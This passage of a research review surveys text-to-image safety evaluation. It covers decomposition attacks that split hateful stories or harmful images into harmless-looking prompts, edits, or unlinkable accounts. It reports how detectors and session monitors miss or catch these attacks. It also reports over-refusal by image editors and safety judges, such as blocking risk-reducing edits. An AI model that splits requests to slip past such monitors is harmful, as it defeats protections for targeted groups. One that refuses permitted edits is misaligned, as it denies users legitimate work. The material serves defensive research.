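Checking whether a concept is still recognisable can miss subtler damage. A generator might still draw dogs after erasure but draw two when the prompt asks for three. Research on erasing single concepts has found side effects on other content. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tested more than 100 concepts with over 1,000 prompts and found that even the best methods struggled to preserve image quality.

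TIFA can help here because its questions cover counts, colours and relations. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used it to score Stable Diffusion 1.4 on harmless prompts after various safety changes. They also reported CLIPScore and FID, which measures how closely a set of generated images resembles real photographs (lower is better). SAGE is their own method.

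| Method | TIFA | Relative drop in TIFA | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 76.3 | none | 26.5 | 17.23 |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 1.2% | 26.4 | 15.93 |
| RECE | 74.8 | 2.0% | 26.0 | 17.51 |
| DES | 71.6 | 6.2% | 25.5 | 16.23 |
| MACE | 62.6 | 18.0% | 23.8 | 24.87 |
| SafeCLIP | 60.1 | 21.2% | 22.3 | 33.40 |

DES is the clearest case of hidden damage. Its FID is better than the original model's and its CLIPScore is only one point lower, but its TIFA score for prompts about food fell by 13.0 points. Yousaf and colleagues argue that CLIPScore and FID do not detect such failures and so make a model look more useful than it is.

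Their own results support this more for FID than for CLIPScore. The smaller losses look slight on CLIPScore, but it ranks all nine safety methods in the same order as TIFA, apart from one tie, so it would have been nearly as useful for choosing a method.

According to Yousaf and colleagues, the cause is that safety training pushes the embeddings of different prompts closer together and changes which prompts are neighbours. This may make it harder for the generator to distinguish "three dogs" from "two dogs". For DES, prompt categories whose embeddings lost more spread also lost more TIFA score (correlation −0.86). This is consistent with the explanation, but 11 categories from one method cannot prove it.

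SAGE adds two terms to the training objective of DES, one that penalises any loss of spread and one that preserves similarities between neighbouring prompts. With SAGE, 1.2% of prompts designed to provoke sexual images succeeded, compared with 67.6% for the original model. In this case, the strong protection had very little effect on harmless pictures.

The tests counted only nudity, however, so they don't show whether SAGE could prevent a harmful combination of ordinary objects.

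### Alignment metrics on split prompts

No published study appears to have run TIFA, the Davidsonian Scene Graph or VQAScore on split harmful prompts and compared the scores with human judgements of harm. Yousaf and colleagues used TIFA only on harmless prompts. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for safety-trained generators, scores safety and prompt adherence separately, but measures adherence with a CLIP score.

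The closest substitute is Zhang and colleagues' UAR, a very small decomposition-based metric. It checks two atomic statements, one for each concept, and gives credit only if both are true.

We can estimate how a metric like TIFA would score the same pictures. Suppose a VQA model answers one question about each concept and agrees with MCCU-ViT. The average of the two answers can't be lower than the share of pictures that show both concepts, so FLUX.1 would score at least 99.35%. Stable Diffusion 1.4 would score between 48.59% and 74.3%, depending on how many of its failed pictures still contain one of the concepts.

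Real metrics would include more questions, such as whether the child is playing the machine. The extra questions would probably widen the gap, since a stronger generator also tends to get relations right more often. VQAScore should be higher for the stronger generator for the same reason.

A direct test could still give a misleading alignment score, because some current vision-language models have had safety training and might decline to answer questions about a hateful picture. This would lower the score, and a developer could mistake the refusal for the image generator's failure to follow the prompt.

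## What happens when the harm is spread over several turns or images?

When a user spreads a request over several turns or images, a filter that checks one step at a time may never receive the harmful combination.

### Stories told one picture at a time

Leng and colleagues studied stories in which every picture is meant to look ordinary. They collected 4,151 public posts from a politics board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, over two weeks in March 2026. Two annotators looked for posts that told a story, which had to have at least two parts and a point that depended on how the parts relate. They agreed that 217 posts qualified and that 64 of these conveyed something hateful or harmful about a group of people. Leng and colleagues dropped nine that involved the sexual exploitation or sexualisation of minors. Of the remaining 55 stories, 43 involve racism against Black people, East Asians or Jewish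 people.

The team rewrote each story as two to five prompts that each describe an ordinary scene. They produced 330 versions across two languages (English and Chinese) and three visual styles. They ran every version three times on each of five image models, for a total of 4,950 sessions. The models made one picture per turn and kept the earlier pictures and instructions as context. If a model refused a prompt, the team sent it once more. They counted a session as a failure if any picture was still missing.

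Only 2.2% to 6.2% of sessions failed, depending on the model, and these failures may include technical errors as well as refusals. Two people then judged whether each of the 4,717 completed stories conveyed hateful intent, and a third settled disagreements.

| Model | Completed, of 990 | Hateful, all completed | Hateful, English | Hateful, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Image | 968 | 80.4% | 96.9% | 64.3% |
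| GPT Image 1.5 | 940 | 82.9% | 99.0% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3 Image | 935 | 97.9% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Image | 945 | 98.6% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| GPT Image 2 | 929 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.1% |

Even if we count every failed session as harmless, 79% to 94% of sessions ended in a hateful story, depending on the model. The two annotators gave the same label in 95.2% of cases, but about 92% of the completed stories were hateful, so two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree about 85% of the time. Still, the rates of hateful stories are so high that a moderate number of wrong labels would not change the conclusion.

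Gemini 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 look safer than the others only because of their results in Chinese. Leng and colleagues examined the pictures and found that both models interpreted the Chinese prompts correctly but often garbled the Chinese characters on signs and in speech bubbles. Stories that depended on those words lost their meaning, and the annotators labelled them harmless. Stable Diffusion 1.4 looked safe in the single-prompt tests for a similar reason.

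Leng and colleagues also say that the newer models complete hateful stories more often than their predecessors. The difference is tiny in English, where all five models score between 96.9% and 99.0%. Nearly all of the increase comes from better Chinese lettering.

The prompts were written to produce these stories, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary users make them. They show that the checks in place during each session, whatever those were, rarely stopped someone using such prompts.

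### One picture made in several steps

A user can also build a single harmful picture from harmless parts. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of asking for the same picture. It tested unified multimodal models, which can both read and produce text and images.

They started with 781 descriptions of harmful pictures. For each description, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four versions of the request:

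- a plain prompt
- a picture and an instruction to edit it
- two pictures and an instruction to combine them
- a four-turn conversation, in which the model makes a picture and then edits it three times.

In the scenario of the child at the gambling machine, the combining version might supply a photograph of a child and one of an arcade. Because all four versions are meant to produce the same result, differences in their success rates should come from the form of the request. Two people checked every scenario, and a third settled disagreements.

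Lee and colleagues used three vision-language models to classify each output as harmful or not, and averaged the results. The table shows the share of harmful outputs for five of the models tested. BAGEL's official software does not support combining pictures.

| Model | Plain prompt | One edit | Two pictures combined | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
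| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | – | 60.2% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6% | 45.5% | 28.5% | 36.0% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% |

In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 produced more harm when combining pictures or editing over several turns than with a plain prompt. Gemini 2.5 also produced more harm in four-turn sessions, but slightly less when combining two pictures. The increases were moderate, between five and ten points. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that both methods make the two commercial systems markedly less safe.

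The open models show the opposite pattern. Lee and colleagues found no sign of a working safety filter in any of them, so splitting the request could not help it get past one and only made the task harder. OmniGen2's lower figure for four turns (17.4%, compared with 31.3% for GPT-5) is therefore not evidence that it is better protected.

For images, both commercial systems refused by blocking the whole request, and most of GPT-5's safe results came from such refusals. Every scenario in UniSAFE is risky, so the benchmark can't measure how many harmless edits the same filters would block.

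The comparison between GPT-5 and Gemini may also be slightly unfair. Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to draw the input pictures and discarded any sample it refused to draw. The remaining pictures had already passed Google's checks once, which may have made them more likely to pass again.

The judges' average risk ratings for 20 combinations of model and task correlated closely with people's averages (0.962). Averaging largely cancels out errors on individual outputs, so this correlation is better evidence for the ranking of models than for any single verdict.

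In these four-turn sessions, the harm appears in the final image, so an image filter could still catch it without the session history, unlike the harm in Leng and colleagues' stories.

### Edits that depend on the uploaded picture

A filter for image edits has to consider the picture and the instruction together. "Make this brighter" is harmless for a holiday photograph but more questionable for hateful propaganda. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether deployed systems consider the picture.

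The EditSafetyBench benchmark has 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures from 11 risk categories. It pairs every picture with the same nine instructions, for 5,940 cases. Three instructions are neutral, such as adjusting the brightness. Three are requests to reduce risk, for example by blurring sensitive details, and three are requests to add or emphasise harmful content. Because every picture gets the same instructions, any difference in results between safe and unsafe pictures must come from the pictures.

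The table shows how often two commercial systems, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1 Mini, allowed the edit.

| Instruction | Gemini, safe picture | Gemini, unsafe picture | GPT, safe picture | GPT, unsafe picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 89.4% | 75.8% | 93.2% | 77.6% |
| Risk-reducing | 88.8% | 79.8% | 92.8% | 79.5% |
| Harmful | 13.1% | 12.7% | 18.5% | 18.3% |

The wording of the instruction affected refusals more than the picture did. Both systems refused more than 80% of the harmful instructions, but less than a quarter of the neutral requests to edit unsafe pictures. They also refused about a fifth of the requests to make an unsafe picture less harmful, which is hard to defend.

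Both systems do respond to pictures, so "vision-blind" is too strong. With neutral instructions, unsafe pictures lowered the share of allowed edits by 13.6 points for Gemini and 15.7 points for GPT. The tiny gaps in the last row are no evidence that a system ignores pictures, because it should refuse a harmful instruction whatever the picture shows. Yang and colleagues also tried 200 everyday photographs unrelated to the risk categories. Gemini refused 3.6% of neutral and risk-reducing edits to these photographs and GPT refused 0.7%, compared with roughly 11% and 7% for the benchmark's safe pictures. Both systems evidently react to a picture's subject even when the picture is harmless.

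As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, it is also debatable whether a system should refuse a neutral edit to an unsafe picture. Refusal is especially doubtful for some categories. "Political" content, for instance, includes pictures of politicians and protests, and refusing to crop a photograph of a protest would protect nobody.

The systems reacted most strongly to sexual pictures. Across all nine instructions, GPT allowed 60.4% of edits to safe pictures in that category and 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. For hate, it allowed slightly more edits to unsafe pictures (68.1%) than to safe ones (65.9%). Yang and colleagues suggest that the categories differ because detectors for sexual images have been developed for many years, whereas hate depends more on context.

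The unsafe pictures in EditSafetyBench are harmful on their own, so they should be easier to catch than a split request. A filter that gives little weight to an already hateful picture seems unlikely to notice when a harmless picture becomes hateful in combination with a harmless instruction. However, these results are for particular systems at one point in time. OpenAI's card for a later product, ChatGPT Images 2.5, describes a check that analyses an uploaded photograph and the instruction together.

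### What detectors miss in a finished story

To measure false alarms, Leng and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart for each of their 55 stories, with the same number of panels and similar people and places. They generated the counterparts with the same models, languages and styles as the hateful stories, so an evaluator can't separate the two groups by drawing style or language.

The match is close but not perfect. In the paper's example pair, the setting and most of the characters stay the same, but one character has a different occupation, carries a different object and says something else at the end. An evaluator might tell the stories apart by one of these details in a single panel, without following the plot. A stricter test, though much harder to write, would build hateful and harmless stories from the same panels in a different order or combination, just as Kiela and colleagues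 swapped captions and pictures between memes.

Leng and colleagues tested Q16 and six other detectors on 969 hateful and 990 harmless stories from the three newest models. They excluded stories from the other two models, which had garbled too much of the Chinese. They stacked the panels into one picture for detectors that accept only one image, and gave the other detectors the panels as separate images in order. They tested two general models both ways.

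| Detector | Stacked: recall | Stacked: false positives | Separate: recall | Separate: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66.7% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.5% | 1.1% | 48.9% | 0.6% |
| Q16 | 34.9% | 8.1% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | – | 25.9% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 7.3% | 1.0% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 4 | – | – | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| LlavaGuard | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | – |

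Three of the four dedicated safety tools caught fewer than one hateful story in ten. Even the best general model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, missed almost a third of the hateful stories.

Leng and colleagues attribute the poor results to existing safeguards mainly judging each prompt or image separately. That may explain why the stories got through during generation, but it doesn't explain why the detectors in the table failed, since each one received the complete story. Llama Guard 4 can read several images at once and still caught only 1.4%, much as it missed nearly all of the harmful image sets that Lv and colleagues tested.

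The 67.5% is not an upper limit for current models either. Flash-Lite and Haiku are small, inexpensive members of their model families, and Leng and colleagues did not test the larger ones. In Lv and colleagues' test, which used different images, two larger general models had higher recall.

### Describing the story before judging it

A platform that receives finished pictures usually doesn't have the prompts. Leng and colleagues tried two ways of improving detection in this situation.

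When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was told to describe the story in words before deciding whether it was hateful, its recall on stacked panels rose from 66.7% to 80.2% and its false-positive rate fell from 3.1% to 0.3%. With separate panels, recall rose from 67.5% to 76.6%, and there were no false positives. The model and the pictures were the same, so some of the original errors must have occurred because the model judged the story without working out what happens from one panel to the next.

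The other was to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 200 hateful and 200 harmless picture sets, with a written explanation for each label. Recall rose from 25.9% to 78.9%, but the false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 5.9%. Describing the story first gives similar recall with far fewer false positives and needs no training data, but it depends on a more capable model.

The training sets came from 30 of the 55 stories, so the test included new pictures of stories used in training. On the other 25 stories, recall was 76.7% and the false-positive rate was 7.1%. The overall figures imply a recall of about 81% on the 30 training stories, so little of the gain seems to come from memorising plots. The drop is much smaller than the one Zhang and colleagues found when they tested their trained filter on unfamiliar pairs of concepts. However, the 25 stories come from the same forum and the same writers as the training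 stories, and many draw on the same stereotypes.

### Reading the session as it grows

The company that runs the image model has an advantage over a platform that receives the finished pictures, because it also has the prompts. It can use a session monitor to stop a story before the model makes the next picture. Leng and colleagues' monitor works as follows:

1. The user sends a prompt, and the system adds it to the list of all earlier prompts in the session.
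2. A separate model, again Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reads the whole list in order and decides whether it conveys hateful intent.
3. If it does, the system blocks the request and ends the session. Otherwise the image model makes the picture, and the process starts again with the next prompt.

In the three-picture gambling story, a filter that receives only the last prompt gets a description of a happy child with a prize. The session monitor also receives the prompts for the coins and the machines, so it can detect that the story is about a child who gambles and wins.

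If the monitor stops such a story too early, it will also block harmless ones. After two prompts, the child might still walk past the machines or hear a warning from a parent. Waiting does little harm if the last picture completes the harmful meaning, although the user still has the earlier pictures. Leng and colleagues report whether the monitor stopped each story, but not at which turn.

They tested it on 110 hateful and 110 harmless series of prompts, one of each for every story in each language. It caught 97.3% of the hateful series (107) and wrongly stopped 1.82% of the harmless ones (2). These figures are rough because there are so few cases. The counts give a precision of 98.2%, slightly higher than the 97.7% reported in the paper.

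The same model caught only 67.5% of hateful stories when it judged the finished pictures directly. The prompts are probably easier to judge because they state in words what each picture should show, including who is speaking and what they say. They also have no poor drawing or illegible lettering. But Leng and colleagues wrote these prompts and described each scene fully, whereas a real user might leave more of the meaning to the pictures.

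When a user uploads the first picture and continues with prompts, the monitor needs the picture as well. Leng and colleagues kept the original picture in every check rather than replacing it with a written summary. This version had a recall of 92.6% and no false positives on all 969 hateful and 990 harmless sets. The lower recall fits the idea that meaning is harder to extract from pictures than from words, although the two tests used different numbers of cases.

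They used a separate model as the judge because image models are unreliable at judging their own sessions. When they asked Gemini 3.1 Image to judge 100 picture sets, it often returned a new or edited picture instead of a verdict. Its accuracy was 68.0% when those replies were counted as mistakes.

### Sequential monitors beyond hateful stories

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, applies the same idea to a wider range of requests. Its dataset, DecomposedHarm, has 4,634 harmful tasks, each with a version split into harmless-looking steps. The tasks include text-to-image requests, questions, and tasks for AI agents, which carry out several actions for a user. The split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

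The monitor is a small, inexpensive language model with carefully written instructions. It evaluates each new step together with the earlier ones. It stopped 93% of the attacks, more than Llama Guard 4 or o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and the paper reports 90% lower costs and 50% less delay. The 93% is an overall figure, not the monitor's recall on image requests, and it doesn't measure how many harmless sessions the monitor would stop.

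A sequential monitor needs much more computation as a session gets longer because it rereads the earlier requests at every turn. If each prompt has 100 words, a session of five turns contains 500 words, but the monitor reads 100 + 200 + 300 + 400 + 500 = 1,500. After 50 turns it has read 127,500 words, more than 25 times the length of the session. Uploaded pictures add to the computation. A developer can reduce it by using a smaller model or keeping a running summary of the session, but a summary may leave out a detail that only becomes important later.

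False alarms add up over the turns, as they do when an evaluator checks every combination of elements. If the monitor had a 1% false alarm rate per turn and its mistakes were independent, it would stop about 39% of harmless sessions within 50 turns. The real increase should be smaller because the monitor rereads mostly the same text each turn, so its mistakes are not independent. Even so, the results for stories of two to five pictures may not hold for longer sessions, such as an afternoon spent making a comic book. Leng and colleagues note that they did not test longer or branching conversations.

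Developers of text chatbots have adapted existing filters in a similar way. *TRACE* (2026) describes a version of Llama Guard 3 that receives the whole conversation after each reply. Its instructions are to count a message as unsafe if the conversation is heading towards something harmful, even if the message looks harmless alone.

Access to the conversation doesn't guarantee good results, however. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared three evaluators with this access on conversations written by people. It measured how often each gave a harmful conversation a higher risk score than a harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, CRA-Net (the paper's own method) scored 0.919, and Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.695.

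The same paper left another dataset out of its main comparison because conversation length could distort the results. For example, if harmful conversations are usually longer, an evaluator can do well just by measuring length.

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVAShield*, face a related difficulty with an evaluator for chatbots that discuss pictures. It reads all the pictures, questions and replies in a conversation, then judges the user and the chatbot separately, which is useful because the chatbot may respond well to a harmful request. But an automated attacker generated the 756 original unsafe conversations, while the 2,000 original safe ones came from an existing collection, so an evaluator could learn to recognise the attacker's style. Huang and colleagues rewrote some of the chatbot's harmful replies into safe ones, which helps with the verdict on the chatbot but leaves the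 user's side unchanged. Leng and colleagues' matched stories are a better test in this respect.

### When requests cannot be linked to one person

A session monitor works only if all the parts arrive in one session, or in sessions the company can connect. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026), Sun, Zhao and colleagues study attacks in which one person makes the requests through identities the company cannot connect.

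Suppose three accounts each ask for one picture from the gambling story. They might belong to three strangers, or to one person who plans to combine the pictures. If the requests, accounts and timing are identical, the service has the same record and must treat both cases the same way. A better model can't solve this, because the record doesn't show who ends up with all three pictures.

The service can still block some requests. Suppose 20 other people want the picture of the gambling machines for harmless reasons, and 200 want the child with the coins. Blocking either picture would stop the story, but blocking the machines would affect fewer people. If the service blocks requests for the machines half of the time, it stops the story half of the time but also blocks an average of 10 harmless requests. To stop the story every time, it would have to block all 20.

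Sun and colleagues prove that this is the best possible result under their assumptions. When the attacker makes only one attempt at each part, the lowest achievable success rate is

*attack success = 1 − B ÷ D*

Here *B* is the average number of harmless requests the service blocks, and *D* is the number it would have to block for complete protection. The success rate can't go below zero. In the example, *D* is 20, and blocking 10 harmless requests gives a success rate of 0.5.

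This trade-off arises only if harmless users want the same parts as the attacker and their requests come from new identities that look just like the attacker's. If only the attacker wanted the parts, the service could block them without affecting harmless users. If harmless users returned through accounts that the service recognised, it could trust those accounts and be stricter with new ones.

In one calculation, an ideal monitor stopped every attack while blocking about 0.80% of the harmless requests for the same parts, because those requests came from stable, recognisable groups. When every harmless user also used a new identity, the monitor had to block 17.54% of these requests. Even the 0.80% result assumes that the attacker tries once, and it weakens quickly if the attacker can try again after a block.

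Sun and colleagues also tested monitors that a company could build, using 91 synthetic programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. They allowed each monitor to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Within those limits, the best monitor in the main test, adapted from the sequential monitor in the DecomposedHarm paper, still let 97.64% of attacks succeed. On a second group of tasks that were new to the monitors, the same design cut attack success to 2.54%, but only by blocking 64.73% of the harmless requests for the same pieces of code.

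The good results for session monitors still hold when the service knows which requests belong together, but the 97.3% recall within sessions can't be applied to requests from unconnected accounts. The tests also used programming tasks, so the exact rates may not carry over to images. A picture story may be harder to divide between accounts, because the characters have to look the same throughout and the model uses earlier pictures in the session to keep them consistent.

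Sun and colleagues suggest that services could link identities more reliably, or use payment or rate limits to make new ones harder to create. These measures can reduce privacy and make the service harder to use. Picture stories can also be checked when someone publishes them, because the platform then receives all the pictures together and can judge the story without knowing which accounts made them. However, the best method that Leng and colleagues tested on finished stories still missed about a fifth of the hateful ones.

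## When does decomposition help a safety judge?

A judge that receives every picture and prompt can still reach the wrong verdict. Smaller questions may make its task easier, depending on what the developer splits.

Splitting the request loses the harmful combination, whereas splitting the safety rule can keep it. The two methods combine their answers differently:

- split request: *harmful if the child is harmful OR the machine is harmful*
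- split rule: *harmful if there is a child AND there is a gambling machine AND the child is playing it*

### From a rule to a verdict

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, describe a judge called CLUE that splits its rules in this way. It uses an existing vision-language model and needs no images labelled by people. A developer supplies a list of rules, and CLUE returns a verdict on each image and the rules it breaks. It works in six steps:

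1. A language model rates how objective each rule is, from 1 to 10, and rewrites rules that score below 9. A ban on "lying on a bed next to someone" scored 7. The new version bans two people lying on a bed and touching, and scored 9.
2. CLIP measures the similarity between the image and each rule, and CLUE skips rules that don't score above 0.22. In tests this removed 67% of the rules and kept 96.6% of those that the images actually broke.
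3. A language model turns each rule into a chain of preconditions joined by AND and OR. It does this once per rule, before any images arrive. A rule about fatal injuries becomes "people are visible OR animals are visible", AND "there are visible, bloody injuries", AND "the injuries seem likely to cause death".
4. The vision-language model answers a yes/no question about each precondition. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
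5. CLUE corrects the score for bias.
6. If the answer is still uncertain, the model reasons about the precondition at length before it decides.

The correction is needed because a model can have a strong expectation before it processes the image. Wang and colleagues found that one model gave many images a score below 0.5 even though they met the precondition, apparently because such scenes are rare in its training data. CLUE therefore asks the same question without the image. If *s* is the score with the image and *s₀* the score without it, the published thresholds simplify to:

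*not met if s < 0.7 × s₀*

*met if s > 0.8 + 0.2 × s₀*

The second threshold is never below 0.8, so a low score never counts as "met" at this point. The main benefit for rare scenes is that CLUE doesn't reject them too early.

The surroundings can also mislead a model. For example, a casino carpet can lead it to predict a gambling machine. For scores between the thresholds, an object detector finds the object the question is about. CLUE then removes that part of the image and repeats the question. If the score drops by more than 0.6, CLUE counts the precondition as met.

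### A worked rule

Suppose that a platform has the rule "no child shown gambling". We can turn it into this chain:

*a child is visible AND (a gambling machine is visible OR a roulette table is visible) AND the child is playing at it*

The table gives invented scores for three pictures. If every question scores 0.10 without an image, CLUE treats scores below 0.07 as "no" and scores above 0.82 as "yes".

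| Precondition | Child plays the machine | Woman plays, child watches | Child plays a machine that looks like a toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child is visible | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A gambling machine is visible | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| A roulette table is visible | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The child is playing at it | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Verdict | Flag | Allow | Allow (wrong) |

A filter that judged the child and the machine separately would allow all three pictures. The chain flags the first and correctly allows the second, but only because its last precondition is about the child. If that precondition were "someone is playing", the chain would also flag the picture in which the woman plays.

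In the third picture, the chain fails because of one confident mistake, although the other answers are right. The score of 0.05 is below 0.07, so CLUE skips the slower reasoning. A score of 0.45 would have led to further checks.

Errors accumulate over a chain of questions, as they do in an alignment score, so splitting a safety rule improves recall only if the smaller questions are sufficiently easier to answer. If errors are independent, a judge that asks three questions must confirm each true precondition about 93% of the time to match one that catches 80% of violations with a single question.

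The same arithmetic reduces false alarms, because the judge flags a harmless picture only if it wrongly answers "yes" to every precondition the picture fails. It would have to make several mistakes to flag a picture of an empty beach, but only one to flag the picture of the woman at the machine, which fails a single precondition.

### What the precondition chains add

To test CLUE, Wang and colleagues generated about 700 images that break one of 14 rules and about 700 borderline images that break none. They compared CLUE with a single query that contains all the rules. The table gives their recall figures and the false-positive rates we calculated from recall and accuracy, assuming the two groups are the same size.

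| Model | Single query: recall | Single query: false positives | CLUE: recall | CLUE: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 36.7% | 0.7% | 88.9% | 16.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 32.3% | 0.5% | 91.2% | 16.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 80.0% | 46.8% | 93.6% | 21.2% |
| InternVL2-76B | 79.7% | 8.7% | 95.9% | 6.3% |

CLUE catches far more violations with the two smallest models, but it wrongly flags about one borderline image in six. With the two larger models, it catches more violations and wrongly flags fewer borderline images. Older filters such as Q16 and LlavaGuard catch less than a third of the violations, but their developers trained them for different rules.

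The chains account for only a small part of these gains. Without them, CLUE still checks one rule at a time and corrects for bias.

| Model | Accuracy without chains | Accuracy with chains |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 82.7% | 87.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 82.2% | 86.2% |

The reported accuracy and F1 (which is high only when precision and recall are both high) imply that the chains raised InternVL2-8B's recall from about 80% to 91% and cut LLaVA's false positives from about 28% to 21%. InternVL2-8B's false positives barely changed, and LLaVA's recall was already about 93%.

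The corrected scoring mattered much more. When Wang and colleagues removed it from the InternVL2-8B version, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 66.6%. The test that hides the central object had a small effect, raising recall from 90.5% to 91.2% and reducing the need for long reasoning.

Rewriting rules also had a large effect in the one case they report. Accuracy rose from 74.0% to 98.0% when they replaced "in a suggestive way" with a specific angle in a rule about poses in swimwear. But an objective rule may no longer forbid exactly what its author intended. For example, the rewritten rule about beds would forbid a picture of a mother asleep with her baby in her arms.

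That rule is still a useful test of combinations because its borderline images include people touching on grass and people on a bed who are not touching. InternVL2-76B flagged none of the violations when asked only whether the content was unsuitable for public viewing. It was right 88.8% of the time with all the rules in one query, and 98.8% with CLUE. But for a rule about decayed bodies, the single query did better than CLUE (95.0% against 87.5%). CLUE seems to help most with rules whose violations a model would not flag if asked only whether the content is unsuitable.

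The evidence is narrow in other ways. Nine of the 14 rules concern nudity, bathing, poses or intimacy, and the other five concern injury, fire or death. None resembles the rule about a child gambling. The vision-language models date from 2024. CLUE was slow with them, taking 22 seconds per image with InternVL2-8B and 102 seconds with InternVL2-76B on four processors.

### Decomposed and whole-image judges on the same images

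CLUE's results are more mixed in a newer test. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods using the same vision-language model, Gemma 4 26B. The rules come from real documents, including the US food code and the British advertising code. In direct prompting, the model is given the rules and asked for a verdict. GUARDEN is the paper's own method. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

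| Method | Food safety | Construction safety | Platform content | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 45.4 | 78.6 | 26.6 | 57.1 |
| CLUE | 71.7 | 72.1 | 57.9 | 44.2 |
| GUARDEN | 84.4 | 86.4 | 69.0 | 74.9 |

CLUE did much better than direct prompting on food and platform content, but worse on construction and advertising. On construction it had higher recall (87.1% against 72.0%), so its lower F1 must come from more false alarms.

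GUARDEN turns each rule into a tree of statements joined by AND, OR and NOT. NOT allows exceptions, such as one for posters that warn against gambling. Each statement at the end of a branch describes an object in some state or a relation between two objects. An object detector, a text reader and a depth model then collect evidence, and a program computes the verdict. When the detector can't find an object, a vision-language model suggests another search term, such as "slot machine" for "gambling device".

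Kim and colleagues attribute GUARDEN's average lead of 17.2 points over CLUE to keeping the logical structure of the rules. That may be part of the reason, but GUARDEN also uses different tools to examine the image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping that structure.

*FVH-Bench* offers a closer comparison between a judge that gives one overall verdict and a judge that checks separate conditions. Both judges examined the same 500 harmful and 200 harmless images. One of the paper's examples is a cheerful cartoon poster with dangerous advice about medicine.

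| Model | Whole-image judge: recall | Decomposed judge: recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.8% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 90.8% |

Neither judge flagged a harmless image, although with 200 images the true false-positive rate could still be about 1.5%. The decomposed judge considers five ways in which a picture can support harm, such as faking evidence or imitating an authority. For each, it checks whether the relevant content is present, whether the harm is substantial and whether the picture supports that harm. It flags the image if all three hold for at least one of the five, unless a harmless context makes the image an exception.

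These conditions are much broader than "there is a dog", and the model has to interpret the whole picture to judge whether they hold. The decomposed judge also has definitions of the harmful functions that the benchmark was designed around, while the whole-image judge has only a general policy on ten areas of risk. The extra recall of about 30 points may therefore come largely from better instructions. A fair test would give both judges the same definitions. Decomposition adds little computation, with an average of 1.57 model calls per image instead of one.

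Research on text shows that splitting a judgement can also make a judge refuse more harmless requests. *PL-Guard* (2026) estimates the probability of each fact relevant to a policy and combines the probabilities with logical rules. It let unsafe answers through in 0.5% of cases, compared with 6.0% for an ordinary language-model judge, but refused 14.4% of harmless requests, compared with 5.2% for the ordinary judge.

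*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) matched the instructions more carefully in a different task, deciding whether a reference text supports an answer. On one dataset, judging partly supported answers as a whole was 14.5 to 33.0 points more accurate than splitting them, depending on the model. On another, splitting the answer was at least as accurate for all four models. These results are a good reason not to assume that smaller questions always help, although they don't come from safety tests.

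### Harms without a matching rule

A precondition chain can't catch a harm that its rules don't cover. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected generated images that people in the Global South had identified as harmful. ShieldGemma 2, an image filter with default categories for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, classified 55.5% of them as safe. ShieldGemma 2 is not a precondition chain, but a chain built from the same three categories would have the same gap until someone who knows the local context added the missing rule.

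A chain also helps little when judging one precondition, such as "the caption and picture together express an insult", is nearly the whole problem. In the image tests reported in *SingGuard* (2026), hateful memes were the hardest category for every model, and no model had an F1 above 0.87 on them.

Stories told over several pictures are also difficult to judge by decomposition. In the three-picture gambling story, no picture shows the child playing because the gambling happens between pictures, so even a chain that receives all three will not detect it. The developer could add the precondition "the pictures together imply that the child gambled", but the judge would then need to understand the whole story to check it.

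### When the policy changes

Rules also differ between platforms. A children's app may forbid every picture of gambling, while a news site may allow a photograph of a child at a slot machine in a report on illegal arcades. A useful judge has to change its verdict on the same picture when the policy changes.

Piao, Yan and colleagues built SafeEditBench to test this (*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, 2026). They made safe versions of unsafe images by changing as little as possible, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the images under five policies, from L1, which allows almost everything, to L5, which forbids even a kiss. The share labelled unsafe rises from 0% under L1 to 59% under L5.

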